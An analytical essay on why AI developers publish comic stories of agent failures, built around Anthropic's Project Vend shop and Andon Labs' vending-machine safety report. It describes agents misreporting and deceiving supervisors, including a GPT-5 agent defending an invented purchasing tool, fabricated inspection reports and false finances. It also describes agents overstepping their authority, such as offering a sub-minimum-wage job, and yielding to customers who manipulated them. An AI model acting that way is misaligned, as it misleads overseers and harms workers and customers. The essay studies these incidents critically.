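# Comic agent failure stories as reputational strategy for AI developers

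## What an AI agent is and why companies publish its mistakes

On April 1, 2025, an AI model running a small shop at Anthropic's San Francisco office told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The model was one of Anthropic's own Claude models, and the public knows about the incident from *Project Vend*, the company's write-up of the experiment. AI developers and the firms that test their models have published a fair number of similar accounts, in which a company describes at length, and with some relish, how its own product went wrong. Publishing them could be honesty, good advertising, or both. Judging which requires some knowledge of the software, because the failures are peculiar to it.

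### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes text in and puts text out. It keeps no memory between calls and cannot act in the world. It can produce text that requests a web search or an email, but other software has to carry out the request, feed the result back and call the model again. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, summarizes this arrangement: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Willison, a programmer and blogger, had avoided the word for years because everyone seemed to mean something different by it, and had collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter.

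Other definitions put more weight on independence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes the pursuit of goals "with little to no human oversight" in its definition. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) needed a working test to catalogue 30 commercial products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They looked for software that does most of its work unsupervised, can change things outside the conversation, and can handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. It also had to pursue a broad objective (their example is "make money") through at least three tool calls without step-by-step guidance. All of these definitions roughly describe an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as email, search and payments, instead of only answering questions.

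Engineers call the instructions, tools and memory around the model its scaffolding. Some use a separate word, "harness", for the loop that calls the model and decides when to stop. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains the distinction and acknowledges that people in the field use both words loosely. The broad sense of scaffolding is enough to follow the stories.

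An agent's scaffolding includes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before it starts work. Anthropic published part of the shopkeeper's prompt. According to the prompt, the model owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt also gave the model a name, an email address and a "home office". The model could pay an hourly fee for physical work by people at Andon Labs, the startup that ran the shop with Anthropic. Although a later line stated that the model was a digital agent, the sentence "You are the owner of a vending machine" had already given it a role, and some of the character that readers later find funny comes from that text.

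Scaffolding also makes it harder to tell what failed, because the same model can behave very differently with other instructions or better tools. Anthropic attributed many of the shop's mistakes to missing scaffolding. That explanation may well be right, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which made the model.

### Why long tasks go wrong in strange ways

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. The shop's full history would not have fit, so the developers gave the agent a tool for keeping notes. The agent lost anything it didn't write down, or wrote down and never looked up. It announced the end of discount codes and was handing them out again within days. That would be worrying in a human manager, but it is ordinary behavior for an agent with a patchy memory.

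Models also hallucinate, which means they confidently state something false or invented. For a while, the shopkeeper directed customers' payments to an account that did not exist. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) objects to the word "hallucination" because it lumps together problems with different causes, such as unclear prompts, missing sources and plausible text that nobody verified. The objection is fair, but the word is still in common use. A person who reads a false sentence in a chat can ignore it, but an agent's false sentence goes into the record that the model reads before its next step. There it looks like any other fact, and the model may build on it.

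Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please people at the expense of accuracy or its task. Developers have some reason to tolerate it, because many users prefer friendly systems, sometimes even over accurate ones, as Ball (2026) points out in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*. A sycophantic AI shopkeeper gives discounts to anyone who asks. Anthropic guessed that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to agree.

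Longer tasks make these failures more likely. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and the steps are independent, it will complete a hundred steps without an error only about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). This is a rough estimate, since real agents catch some of their errors, which improves their odds, and one error makes the next more likely, which worsens them. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the things leading systems still struggled with. Even so, these mechanisms do not fully explain the blazer episode, and Anthropic wrote that it did not understand what had triggered it.

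The weaknesses have shrunk a good deal since then. Bengio and colleagues estimate that in early 2025, when the shop was running, agents could reliably complete only coding tasks that take a human programmer under ten minutes. As of December 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The usual measure of this progress comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human task time at which its predicted chance of success is 50 percent. In METR's May 2026 report, summarized in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the best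 public models had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a wide margin of error (5 to 61 hours). At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon was about an hour and a half. That month METR also warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because its tasks were no longer hard enough.

A blunder from 2025 may still show how agents fail, even though it doesn't measure what they can do now. METR cautions that its tasks are much cleaner than real jobs, which involve other people and have no automatic score. Shopkeeping is one of these messier jobs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability, which includes behaving the same way twice and recognizing when failure is likely. Their paper dates from February 2026, and the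 field moves quickly enough that its findings may be out of date.

### What makes a failure story comic

A comic failure story is a published account of an agent's mistake in which the harm is small, the agent appears as a humanlike character, and the story is told to amuse. The term excludes accounts of serious harm, such as an agent deleting a customer's records, even if they are told with dry humor. It also excludes silly incidents that are only logged in a spreadsheet.

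The smallness of the harm needs care, because it can be a fact about the setting and not about the agent. Rabanser and colleagues offer a useful way to see this. They score an agent's safety as

1 − (probability of breaking a rule) × (average severity when it does),

with severity set at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Take an agent that breaks a rule in one task out of ten. If the violations are all minor, it scores 0.975. If they are all serious, it scores 0.9. The agent is equally prone to break rules in both cases. An office fridge keeps the severity down and does nothing about the probability. The researchers also leave this score out of their overall average, since an average would bury a rare catastrophe under many harmless runs.

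The name Claudius helps make Anthropic's shopkeeping agent a character, though the company wrote that it chose the name only to distinguish the agent from more normal uses of Claude. In the same write-up, Anthropic gives Claudius a performance review and says it would not hire the agent. A photograph of the shop is captioned "The future as a mini-fridge." The same facts would not be funny in a table of pricing errors. The write-up also has sober passages, including a warning that similar mishaps would carry higher stakes if AI-run businesses became common.

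Who tells a failure story matters, because tellers differ in what they have seen and in how much reason they have to protect the company. A developer has seen the whole experiment and chooses which parts to write up. A testing partner such as Andon Labs has seen nearly as much, but has reason to build its own reputation and keep the developer as a client. Journalists choose what to report, but only from what they get to see. *What Is Claude?*, Lewis-Kraus's *New Yorker* article, describes the shop's fridge in the company's lunchroom, but eight of the company's ten floors were closed to outsiders. Lewis-Kraus also added to the character by asking Claude what Claudius might look like and printing the answer, a rounded console with a friendly face of amber light. Users have the least reason to protect the company, but they know only what happened to them. Other writers then retell these accounts.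 Willison's *Project Vend* passed the shop's story on to blog readers as "what could possibly go wrong?" news.

### What the stories might do for a company

A comic story about an agent's failure could affect its developer's reputation in three ways. It could make the developer look candid, because a firm that publishes its own embarrassing mistakes seems unlikely to be hiding much. It could humanize the model, so that people think of it as a likeable bungler rather than a product. It could also make failure seem benign.

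AI developers can signal candor easily because the industry discloses little about safety. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their catalogue, and only four of the 30 agents had a safety evaluation of the agent itself. When they invited the companies to correct their entries, four gave substantive comments. By comparison, a few pages about a badly run shop look generous. The claim that these stories signal candor would be stronger if readers rated the publisher as more honest and it also published its serious failures, and weaker if readers were unmoved or the publisher released only funny failures.

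Brookings reports that named personas and personality cues can make people see a system as more human and trust it more, and argues that humanlike language shifts responsibility away from the companies that build the system. Ball describes a serious example. In January 2026, people were using Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate sexualized images of women and underage girls. Several major outlets reported that Grok had apologized or that xAI was fixing its safeguards. A user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology", and journalists had mistaken the output for a company statement. xAI's press office had sent Reuters only a three-word stock reply attacking the media. To test the effect in comic stories, a researcher could give people the same facts with and without a named character. More warmth or trust among those who met the character would support the claim about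 humanizing, while indifference or unease would count against it.

If people who read a funny account of an agent's failure judged it safer to let an agent handle, say, payroll than people who read a plain account did, that would support the claim that comedy makes failure seem benign. If they judged it equally or more dangerous, that would undermine the claim. Whether the failure was actually benign depends on whether the same fault occurs where more is at stake. Tone can also make a failure seem more dangerous than it is. Goldman (2025), a journalist at *Fortune*, argued that neither hiding test results nor turning every safety issue into a "salacious headline about AI gone rogue" keeps the public safe.

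### Plan or effect

People who call these stories a reputational strategy may mean that someone planned them to improve the company's standing, or only that they have this effect, whether or not anyone intended it. Showing that they were planned requires mandates, internal messages, testimony, or a pattern in what the company releases and withholds. The effect has to be measured in audiences, and an experiment on readers cannot establish why the author wrote the story.

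There is some indirect evidence about Anthropic's intent. The company published its account of the shop under its Frontier Red Team. A red team deliberately tries to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's team was unique among AI companies in having a mandate both to evaluate the models and to publicize its findings widely. This made publicity part of the team's job, but it does not imply that the team was supposed to be funny. Columbia SIPA's *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* (2025) quotes Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at the school, as saying that a team's place in the organization chart shapes its incentives.

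Anthropic had an obvious commercial motive. Kahn reports in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that the company's emphasis on safety was helping it win over big business. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the company, accuses Anthropic of using a "veneer of safety" to market itself. That accusation concerns the company's whole public posture and doesn't establish why anyone wrote up the vending machine experiment. Lewis-Kraus suggests that the shop, like many of the company's experiments, also came partly from a desire to see what Claude was "like". The people who ran it may simply have found it funny.

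## Anthropic's office shop and the blue blazer, 2025

Project Vend grew out of Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs test in which a model runs a simulated vending business for a long period. The project moved the idea to a real fridge and real customers. Anthropic explained that agents are worth far more to the economy if they can work for days or weeks without human intervention, and that a small shop was a simple way to see how close they were. If a model couldn't run one, "vibe management" would not soon follow "vibe coding", the habit of letting a model write software without reading much of the code.

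### The setup

Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month under the name Claudius. Anthropic's chart of the shop's finances covers March 13 to April 17, 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. The shop was a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices in the checkout system and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging service. It chose the stock and was allowed to go beyond snacks and drinks.

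Part of the setup was simulated. Claudius was instructed to buy from wholesalers but was not told that the wholesaler was Andon Labs. It could lose real money and annoy real colleagues, but it could not write to strangers because its email tool did not send real email.

The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It handled the worst requests fairly well. Daniel Freeman, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, told TIME that it refused to sell methamphetamine, and Lewis-Kraus reports that it turned down an inquiry about broadswords and flails on the grounds that medieval weapons "aren't suitable for a vending machine". It was also good at finding products. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it soon found two suppliers. When someone else suggested taking pre-orders, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service.

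### How the shop lost money

The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800, according to TIME, which got the research from Anthropic before publication. The best-known loss began when an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others joined in. Claudius ordered about 40 cubes and sold most of them at a loss because it had quoted prices without looking up what they cost. Anthropic attributed the steepest drop on its chart to this purchase.

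Discounts hurt the shop more steadily. Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25 percent off, and one of them pointed out that "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". If nearly everyone pays three-quarters of the listed price, the shop has to list each item at a third above cost to break even. Claudius agreed that the employee had made an excellent point, but the discounts soon returned. Kevin Troy of Anthropic's red team told TIME that appeals to fairness often worked, as when a customer complained that a colleague had a discount code and he didn't.

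Anthropic later made a video about the project, and the transcript in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business* shows how one concession led to another. An employee persuaded Claudius that he was Anthropic's "preeminent legal influencer" and got a discount code for his followers. When another customer bought something expensive and mentioned the code, Claudius gave the employee a free tungsten cube. Other employees then began claiming to be influencers.

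Most of these errors look like sycophancy, but one of the most quoted does not. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. A sycophantic agent would have ordered the drink. Claudius failed to notice a good deal even when a customer proposed it, and the $85 it passed up would have covered roughly two-fifths of the shop's loss. It was similarly inattentive when setting prices. It raised a price in response to demand only once, taking a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95, and it kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free.

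### March 31 and April 1

On the afternoon of March 31, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no Sarah worked there. When a real employee of the firm pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight, it wrote that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its original contract with Andon Labs. It then began writing as if it were human.

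On the morning of April 1, Claudius promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. In a message that TIME printed in part, it told an employee that it was already standing at the vending machine and would "be here until 10:30 AM". Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry a parcel. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff, who probably received none of them because its email tool was a dummy.

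The episode ended after Claudius noticed that it was April Fools' Day. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic security, which never happened, at which someone told it that it believed it was human because of a prank. Claudius gave this explanation to the puzzled employees and went back to selling snacks.

Anthropic offered one clue by acknowledging that parts of the setup were "somewhat deceptive" and that Claudius had discovered some of them, such as that it was using Slack when its instructions mentioned email. The deception doesn't explain the blazer, but the agent had more basis for suspecting its business partner than short versions of the story suggest, because the partner really was posing as a wholesaler.

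### How Anthropic told it

Anthropic's account is comic mainly because it reads like a job review. It describes what Claudius did well, what it did badly and how it might improve, as a patient manager would for a disappointing new hire. This form leads readers to compare Claudius's failures with those of a person who is bad at a job but can usually be trained.

Emotional language has a similar effect. In Anthropic's account, Claudius shows "zeal" in responding to its customers' craze for metal cubes, becomes "irked" with Andon Labs and is "alarmed" by its own confusion. These words describe the tone of text a model produced, and nobody knows whether any emotion lay behind it, but they make the episode much easier to follow. Much of the humor came from the customers, before anyone wrote the episode up. Troy told TIME that once enough people were buying tungsten from a refrigerator run by an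 AI, the buying itself "becomes funny".

The order of the post matters more than the jokes, because Anthropic based its forecast on the failures it thought it understood. At the end of the job review, before mentioning Sarah or the blazer, it concluded that AI middle managers are "plausibly on the horizon". It reasoned that better tools and smarter models could probably fix many of the failures, and that an AI needs only to match human performance at lower cost in some cases. This is a fair argument about the pricing and the discounts. Anthropic proposed stronger prompts, software for tracking customers, and perhaps training that rewards sound business decisions. But it could not explain the identity episode, which comes next in the post, and so proposed no specific fix for it.

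After telling the blazer story, Anthropic wrote that it would not predict an economy full of agents with identity crises from one example, but that the episode illustrated "the unpredictability of these models in long-context settings", meaning tasks where the model must work from a long accumulated record. It warned that such behavior could distress customers and coworkers. Anthropic also connected how quickly Claudius turned on Andon Labs to findings by its own alignment researchers, who had seen models act so righteously and over-eagerly that they might put legitimate businesses at risk.

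Two further warnings apply well beyond the office. One is about failures that cascade through an economy in which many agents run on similar models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand shops each have an agent with a 1 percent chance of breaking down each day. If the breakdowns are independent, about ten shops have trouble each day and the rest can cover for them. If the agents all share a weakness and the same event triggers it, there may be no trouble for months and then a thousand failures at once. The worst day is far worse, though the average number of failures is the same. A story about one eccentric shopkeeper can't illustrate this risk, because it comes from many shops failing together.

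Anthropic's other warning was that criminals could use capable business agents to finance their activities, and that more intelligent and autonomous AIs might themselves have reason to acquire resources without human oversight. This warning is about agents that succeed, so a shop that lost about $200 on paperweights does not support it. A reader who has just been laughing at the shop may also find the warning hard to take seriously.

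### Which warnings the press repeated

The press reports compared here show what happened to these warnings when other people retold the story. They are examples, not a measured sample, so they can't be used to estimate percentages.

Press coverage repeated the warning about unpredictability most. The Decoder included it, along with the point about over-eager models. So did the trade publication Vending Times, in *AI agent experiences identity crisis in vending business experiment* (2025). ZME Science told the story for laughs but also asked what happens when agents that run shops or manage people "break character". The New World's *Meet Claude, the $14bn AI that thinks it wears a tie* opened with the blazer and argued seriously against giving erratic systems access to inboxes and bank accounts, though that argument was the columnist's and not Anthropic's. Evidently, a comic account can still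 include the warning.

Serious coverage can also omit Anthropic's warnings. TIME led with the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate nearly half of entry-level white-collar jobs. It included Freeman's question about the risks of models "wielding millions to billions of dollars" and the middle-manager forecast, but left out the warnings about unpredictability and cascading failures. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude stocked a fridge with metal cubes* omitted Anthropic's sentence about unpredictability but quoted the sentences immediately before and after it, which disclaimed a future full of identity crises and described higher stakes. Engadget's readers therefore learned that the subject deserved research, but not what Anthropic thought the episode had illustrated.

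Among these reports, only TAO Daily's *Anthropic tests AI running a real business with bizarre results*, a repost of a trade article, mentioned cascading effects. It also mentioned criminals, but none of the reports repeated the warning about AIs that acquire resources for themselves. PC Gamer's *Anthropic tasked an AI with running a vending machine in its offices* came closest, quoting Anthropic's remark that an AI able to improve itself and earn money would be a new kind of economic and political actor.

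| Report | Unpredictability | Cascading failures | AIs acquiring resources | Middle-manager forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | no | no | no | yes |
| Engadget | no | no | no | yes |
| The Decoder | yes | no | no | in milder words |
| TAO Daily | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Vending Times | yes | no | no | no, the opposite |

The most likely explanation is that news stories keep a warning when the anecdote itself demonstrates it. The blazer story shows that the agent was unpredictable. The warnings about cascades and the pursuit of resources need a separate argument about a future economy, which a short news story has little room for. If so, the choice of anecdote determines which risks the public hears about, whatever else the publisher writes.

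Some writers found the story reassuring. Tom's Guide's *AI was given a 9-5 job for a month as an experiment* repeated none of the warnings and told business owners they could "rest easy" for quite a while. It also described the shop as almost bankrupt, though its net worth had fallen by only about a fifth. Vending Times quoted the warning about unpredictability but concluded that companies run entirely by AI remained "a distant prospect", nearly the opposite of Anthropic's forecast. The forecast has held up better than the reassurance, since a second phase of the project, with a reworked system, made a modest profit. Readers who laughed at Claudius and concluded that such agents were far off had misjudged the pace of change, despite Anthropic's forecast.

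### What Anthropic volunteered and what it kept

Two of the reporters explicitly credited Anthropic with candor. PC Gamer called the post "surprisingly open", and Tom's Guide called the company "refreshingly honest". But publishing the story also carried some risk of ridicule. Al-Sibai's *Anthropic Let an AI Agent Run a Small Shop* called the results "nothing short of hilarious", mocked Anthropic's claim that the agent had come close to success, and treated the episode as proof that AI manages things badly.

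How much credit Anthropic deserves depends on how much the disclosure hurt it. It published a chart of a business losing money, but the sum was trivial, and by the time of the post in late June the company had already released Claude 4, so the embarrassing results came from an older model. Admitting that it could not explain the identity episode was more damaging. Anthropic sells its models to businesses, and buyers don't like to hear that the maker doesn't know why its product spent a night claiming to be a man in a tie. A purely promotional account could have kept the cubes and left out the identity episode, but it was also the most entertaining part, and nearly every report featured it.

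Anthropic did not publish the full logs. It released an excerpt of the system prompt, a few screenshots and its own narrative, but not the agent's notes, where one would naturally look for the cause of a delusion that lasted overnight. Without the notes, outsiders can't tell whether Claudius recovered on its own. In June Anthropic wrote that the agent "eventually realized" what day it was, which suggests that it did, but in the later video someone "pointed out" the date to it. The difference matters because an agent that notices its own confusion is safer to leave unsupervised than one that needs a person to supply an excuse.

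The records might also show whether the date caused the trouble. Models are trained on many April Fools' jokes, so a model that had access to the date could have treated it as a cue to behave foolishly. Anthropic stated that no part of the episode was a joke, and the first false claim came on the afternoon before April Fools' Day. Both facts count against this explanation but don't rule it out.

In February 2026, Lewis-Kraus reported in the *New Yorker* that one employee had obtained a 100 percent discount, and that a one-day fire sale of cubes had cut the shop's net worth by 17 percent. Most of what Landymore presented as a revelation in *Vending Machine Run by Claude More of a Disaster Than Previously Known* was already in Anthropic's original post, including the soft drink, the invented account on the payment app Venmo and the unsellable Coke Zero. The post also had a chart with a steep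 drop caused by the cubes.

Lewis-Kraus reports that after customers complained about unfulfilled orders, Claudius wrote to the management of Andon Labs about the "concerning behavior" and "unprofessional language and tone" of an employee who was supposed to be helping it. Claudius said it had also phoned the firm's main office to complain. Axel Backlund, a co-founder, replied that Claudius had hallucinated the call and that the firm had no main office. Claudius then said it remembered visiting Evergreen Terrace, so this seems to be the same quarrel that Anthropic described in June as a disagreement over Sarah.

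Anthropic's version makes the episode look more harmless than it was by leaving out a complaint that appears in Lewis-Kraus's version. There, the agent complains about a real worker to that worker's bosses and cites a phone call that never took place. Backlund knew better than to believe it, but a manager who routinely trusted the agent's reports might have disciplined the worker. Anthropic may have omitted the complaint to spare the worker, to save space, or because it spoiled the tone, and nothing it has published shows which.

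Later retellings were even lighter. In December 2025 Anthropic summed the episode up as "a strange identity crisis" in which Claudius said it was a human in a blue blazer. The video, which runs under six minutes, kept the Simpsons' address and the red tie, according to the transcript at Learning Library. It also added a comic detail: Claudius insisted it had been at the shop that morning and the staff had missed it. The video left out the emails to security and the invented meeting, which the agent had written into its own records as false evidence and then used to reassure the people supervising it.

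## The same vending machines described as comedy and as a safety problem

Anthropic's retellings of the blazer episode grew lighter, but Andon Labs published a much more serious account of the vending machines. Its *Safety Report* (2025) came out on August 28, about two months after Anthropic's post about the first shop. Anthropic published *Project Vend: Phase two* in December. The two accounts cover overlapping deployments and describe some very similar behavior, which *Safety Report* presents as a safety problem and *Phase two* presents mostly as comedy.

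The Safety Report covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and firms close to the industry. Six language models ran them, more than 500 people used them, and sales came to over $14,000. Andon Labs anonymized its examples, but in two of them the shop is called "Vendings and Stuff", the name that Claudius chose for its business, according to Anthropic. The evidence shows only that the documents overlap. The name doesn't place either example in Anthropic's lunchroom, because one of the agents using it ran on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model.

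Andon Labs' staff read almost all the customer conversations. They could not read everything the agents wrote to themselves and each other, so they had other language models check short, overlapping stretches and report obvious problems. They also occasionally gave longer stretches of the history to a reasoning model. The firm acknowledged that its real-time monitors often had too little of the record to tell whether an agent was being truthful. It also gave the agents a place for private notes and told them nobody else could see it, but monitored it.

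### What Andon Labs filed under its safety headings

The report has headings for misalignment, deception, power-seeking and escalation, as well as economic performance and scaffolding faults. Many of the incidents under them are as funny as anything in Project Vend.

In one, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 had declared a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1. A customer who saw nothing worth buying asked for credit to use later, and the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. A second customer offered $1,000 for a thousand of these credits. The agent first misread this as $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. When the customer asked it to do the math correctly, it arrived at $50,000 of credit. It then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of that credit. Andon Labs put the loss at $49,000.

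The debt was in store credit, so no cash had left the shop. After someone asked whether the sale made financial sense, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually canceled the Happy Hour orders, which included a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. Its message to Andon Labs is more troubling than the sale. The agent listed the customers' high trust ratings ahead of the losses, because a customer had earlier persuaded it to score everyone for trust in every message. It also called the $1,000 a "major cash injection", although the customer had apparently paid with the shop's own credit. A supervisor who relied on that message would have thought the shop had money it didn't have.

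Andon Labs classified the Cybertruck incident as misalignment, a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developers or users intend. Like Anthropic, it attributed such behavior to the models' training as helpful chatbots. It put an email to MIT in the same category. A customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget had asked the agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to a partnership program at MIT's computer science laboratory, introducing the vending business as "a B2B services company" and proposing a meeting about licensing, but a human reviewer stopped it.

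Human approval also prevented the loss in an incident listed under scaffolding failures. The agents could see only Slack users' names, so someone made a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and talked an agent into selling MacBooks for $5 each. Andon Labs never placed the order, because a person still had to make the final purchase. In both cases, the agent's judgment had already failed when the approval step prevented harm.

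The invented purchasing tool is harder to treat as comedy. Axel Backlund of Andon Labs asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it was using Amazon. It replied that an internal script logged in to the company's account, filled a cart and waited for a human to click. When Backlund asked for more detail, the agent named the browser software and said where the script kept its login details. He said he didn't think the tool existed and asked whether the agent was lying. It denied any deception and said he couldn't see the script because it ran on a separate server. He asked for the tool's name and inputs, and it gave both, including a checkout link that expired after 15 minutes. He then warned that he might replace the model or shut the system down permanently, and asked if it was completely sure. It promised to stop preparing carts "unless you re-enable that workflow" and moved on to an order for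 an Apple Watch.

Andon Labs wrote that most false statements by its agents were unintentional, and that the agent usually apologized when someone pointed one out. In this case, the agent answered every question with a new detail that protected the first falsehood. The firm wrote cautiously that this "more closely resembles intentional deception". Without seeing GPT-5's reasoning, nobody can tell whether the model was hiding something or only keeping its answers consistent with what it had already written.

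Two examples from gpt-oss-20b do include the reasoning. When Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' other founder, asked who set the shop's prices, the agent described a pricing team of four. When he asked for their names, the model reasoned that it had no actual names and should not fabricate real ones, then decided that generic ones were acceptable and named Alex Martinez and three others. Petersson also asked for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. The model noted that it had no such file, considered how to make a link look plausible, and told him that the inspection had found no fire hazards. It also said it had emailed him the document, which it had no means of doing. Andon Labs put this example in the appendix, though it may be the most serious incident of all because people rely on safety inspections.

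The findings on power-seeking were mostly good. The agents tried to win customers and enter new markets, as a growing business would, but none tried to collect sensitive information and none refused maintenance or shutdown. In one deployment, two operations agents worked under a CEO agent for months without trying to overrule or bypass it. The agent in the Amazon exchange also did not resist when Backlund threatened to shut it down. Still, an agent running a vending machine has little to gain from resisting, and these were models from mid-2025. In *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, Petersson and Backlund said that later Claude models had repeatedly fixed prices with competitors in simulation.

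### How Anthropic told phase two

Anthropic's December post describes an agent that had become better at its job. Claudius had moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It had customer-tracking software, a web browser for comparing prices, and an inventory list that showed what each item had cost. The business had expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a loss had largely disappeared, and according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Anthropic's chart shows none from October on. This may partly explain why the two documents differ in mood, because in August Andon Labs could still write that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit.

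Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedure. In the first phase, Claudius had tended to quote a low price and an optimistic delivery date immediately. Its new instructions made it research both before answering, so prices and waits increased but became more realistic. "Bureaucracy matters", the company concluded. It also acknowledged that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. That makes the improvement hard to interpret, since the shop would do better under any manager if customers pushed less for discounts.

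The funniest addition was a second agent, Seymour Cash, which served as CEO. Anthropic introduced Seymour to put pressure on Claudius, and Petersson told Latent Space that the prompt pushed Seymour hard to be "super capitalistic". Claudius had to report to Seymour and ask permission for special deals. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests to go easy on a customer but approved about eight times as many.

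Refunds meanwhile tripled and store credits doubled. A discount gives up part of the price and a refund gives up all of it, so the extra refunds could easily cancel out the savings from fewer discounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop selling $10 items used to grant a hundred discounts of $2.50 and ten refunds, which cost it $250 + $100 = $350. After cutting discounts by 80 percent and tripling refunds, it grants twenty discounts and thirty refunds, which cost $50 + $300 = $350. Anthropic recognized the problem and wrote that the business may have started to make money "in spite of the CEO".

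Anthropic printed one of Seymour's messages to Claudius as an example of Seymour's overdramatic style. In it, Seymour congratulates Claudius on the day's revenue, sets a quarterly target of $15,000 and ends with "Build the empire." Seymour also gives current revenue as $2,649.20 and the remaining gap as $12,287.25, when the difference is $12,350.80. Anthropic did not remark on the error, which is small but was made by the agent responsible for supervising the finances.

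The post describes, under the joking title "Rogue traders", how an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly. If the price rose to $0.80, the shop would owe the engineer the $60 difference, and if it fell, the engineer would owe the shop the difference. Another employee then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 prohibits such contracts, and Seymour canceled it with an apology for "the initial overreach".

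Few human shopkeepers would have known that law either. The offer of a security job is more informative about the agent. After an employee reported seeing people take items without paying, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then asked the employee to become its security officer and began negotiating pay, offering $10 an hour. That was well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. When a colleague pointed this out, Claudius replied that the job would have needed the CEO's approval anyway. Anthropic presented these incidents as signs of "concerning levels of naïveté". A safety engineer might have written that the agent exceeded its authority and started to arrange something illegal.

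Claudius also lost track of who was in charge. When Anthropic's staff voted on a name for Seymour, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for it. The colleague then proposed "Big Mihir" instead, and Claudius ended up announcing that Mihir himself was CEO. In Anthropic's version, the project's overseers had to "wrest control back". In Petersson's version, the human CEO resigned the next day, and an earlier candidate had collected 164,000 votes by claiming that Tim Cook had pledged the support of every Apple employee. Both versions are funny, and in both an agent accepted a change in its chain of command because a customer told it to.

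### Eternal transcendence and nuclear payments

The documents differ most clearly on what the agents wrote when people left them alone. In one example from the Safety Report, a CEO agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 was waiting for Andon Labs staff to handle customer refunds by hand. Only one task was blocked, and the staff had been silent for about half an hour. The agent's reasoning filled with capital letters and skulls as it described an "EMPIRE NUCLEAR PAYMENT APOCALYPSE" in which the payment system had been annihilated. The agent also created many notes and tasks in the same style, none of practical use.

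Andon Labs called this escalation. It observed that the language grew more extreme over time as models interacted with themselves and one another, and that it was usually most grandiose between agents. In extreme cases, the apparent urgency kept agents from using their tools efficiently. The firm also warned of "potentially catastrophic misunderstandings" but did not explain how one would happen. One could plausibly start in the records that agents work from. In a snack shop, the phrase "payment system annihilated" leads to useless notes, but at a company that moves other people's money, a second agent might read it as a status report and halt every transfer.

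Anthropic wrote that its staff sometimes woke up to find that Claudius and Seymour "had been dreamily chatting all night" about "eternal transcendence". In the excerpt it printed, the two agents congratulate each other on 12 hours and 47 minutes of work, $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". The shops were on two continents, so the message was inaccurate as well as mystical. Anthropic concluded that a more disciplined leader might have made the shop more profitable. It did not mention any risk from such messages, and it reported that "more aggressive prompting" eventually solved the problem.

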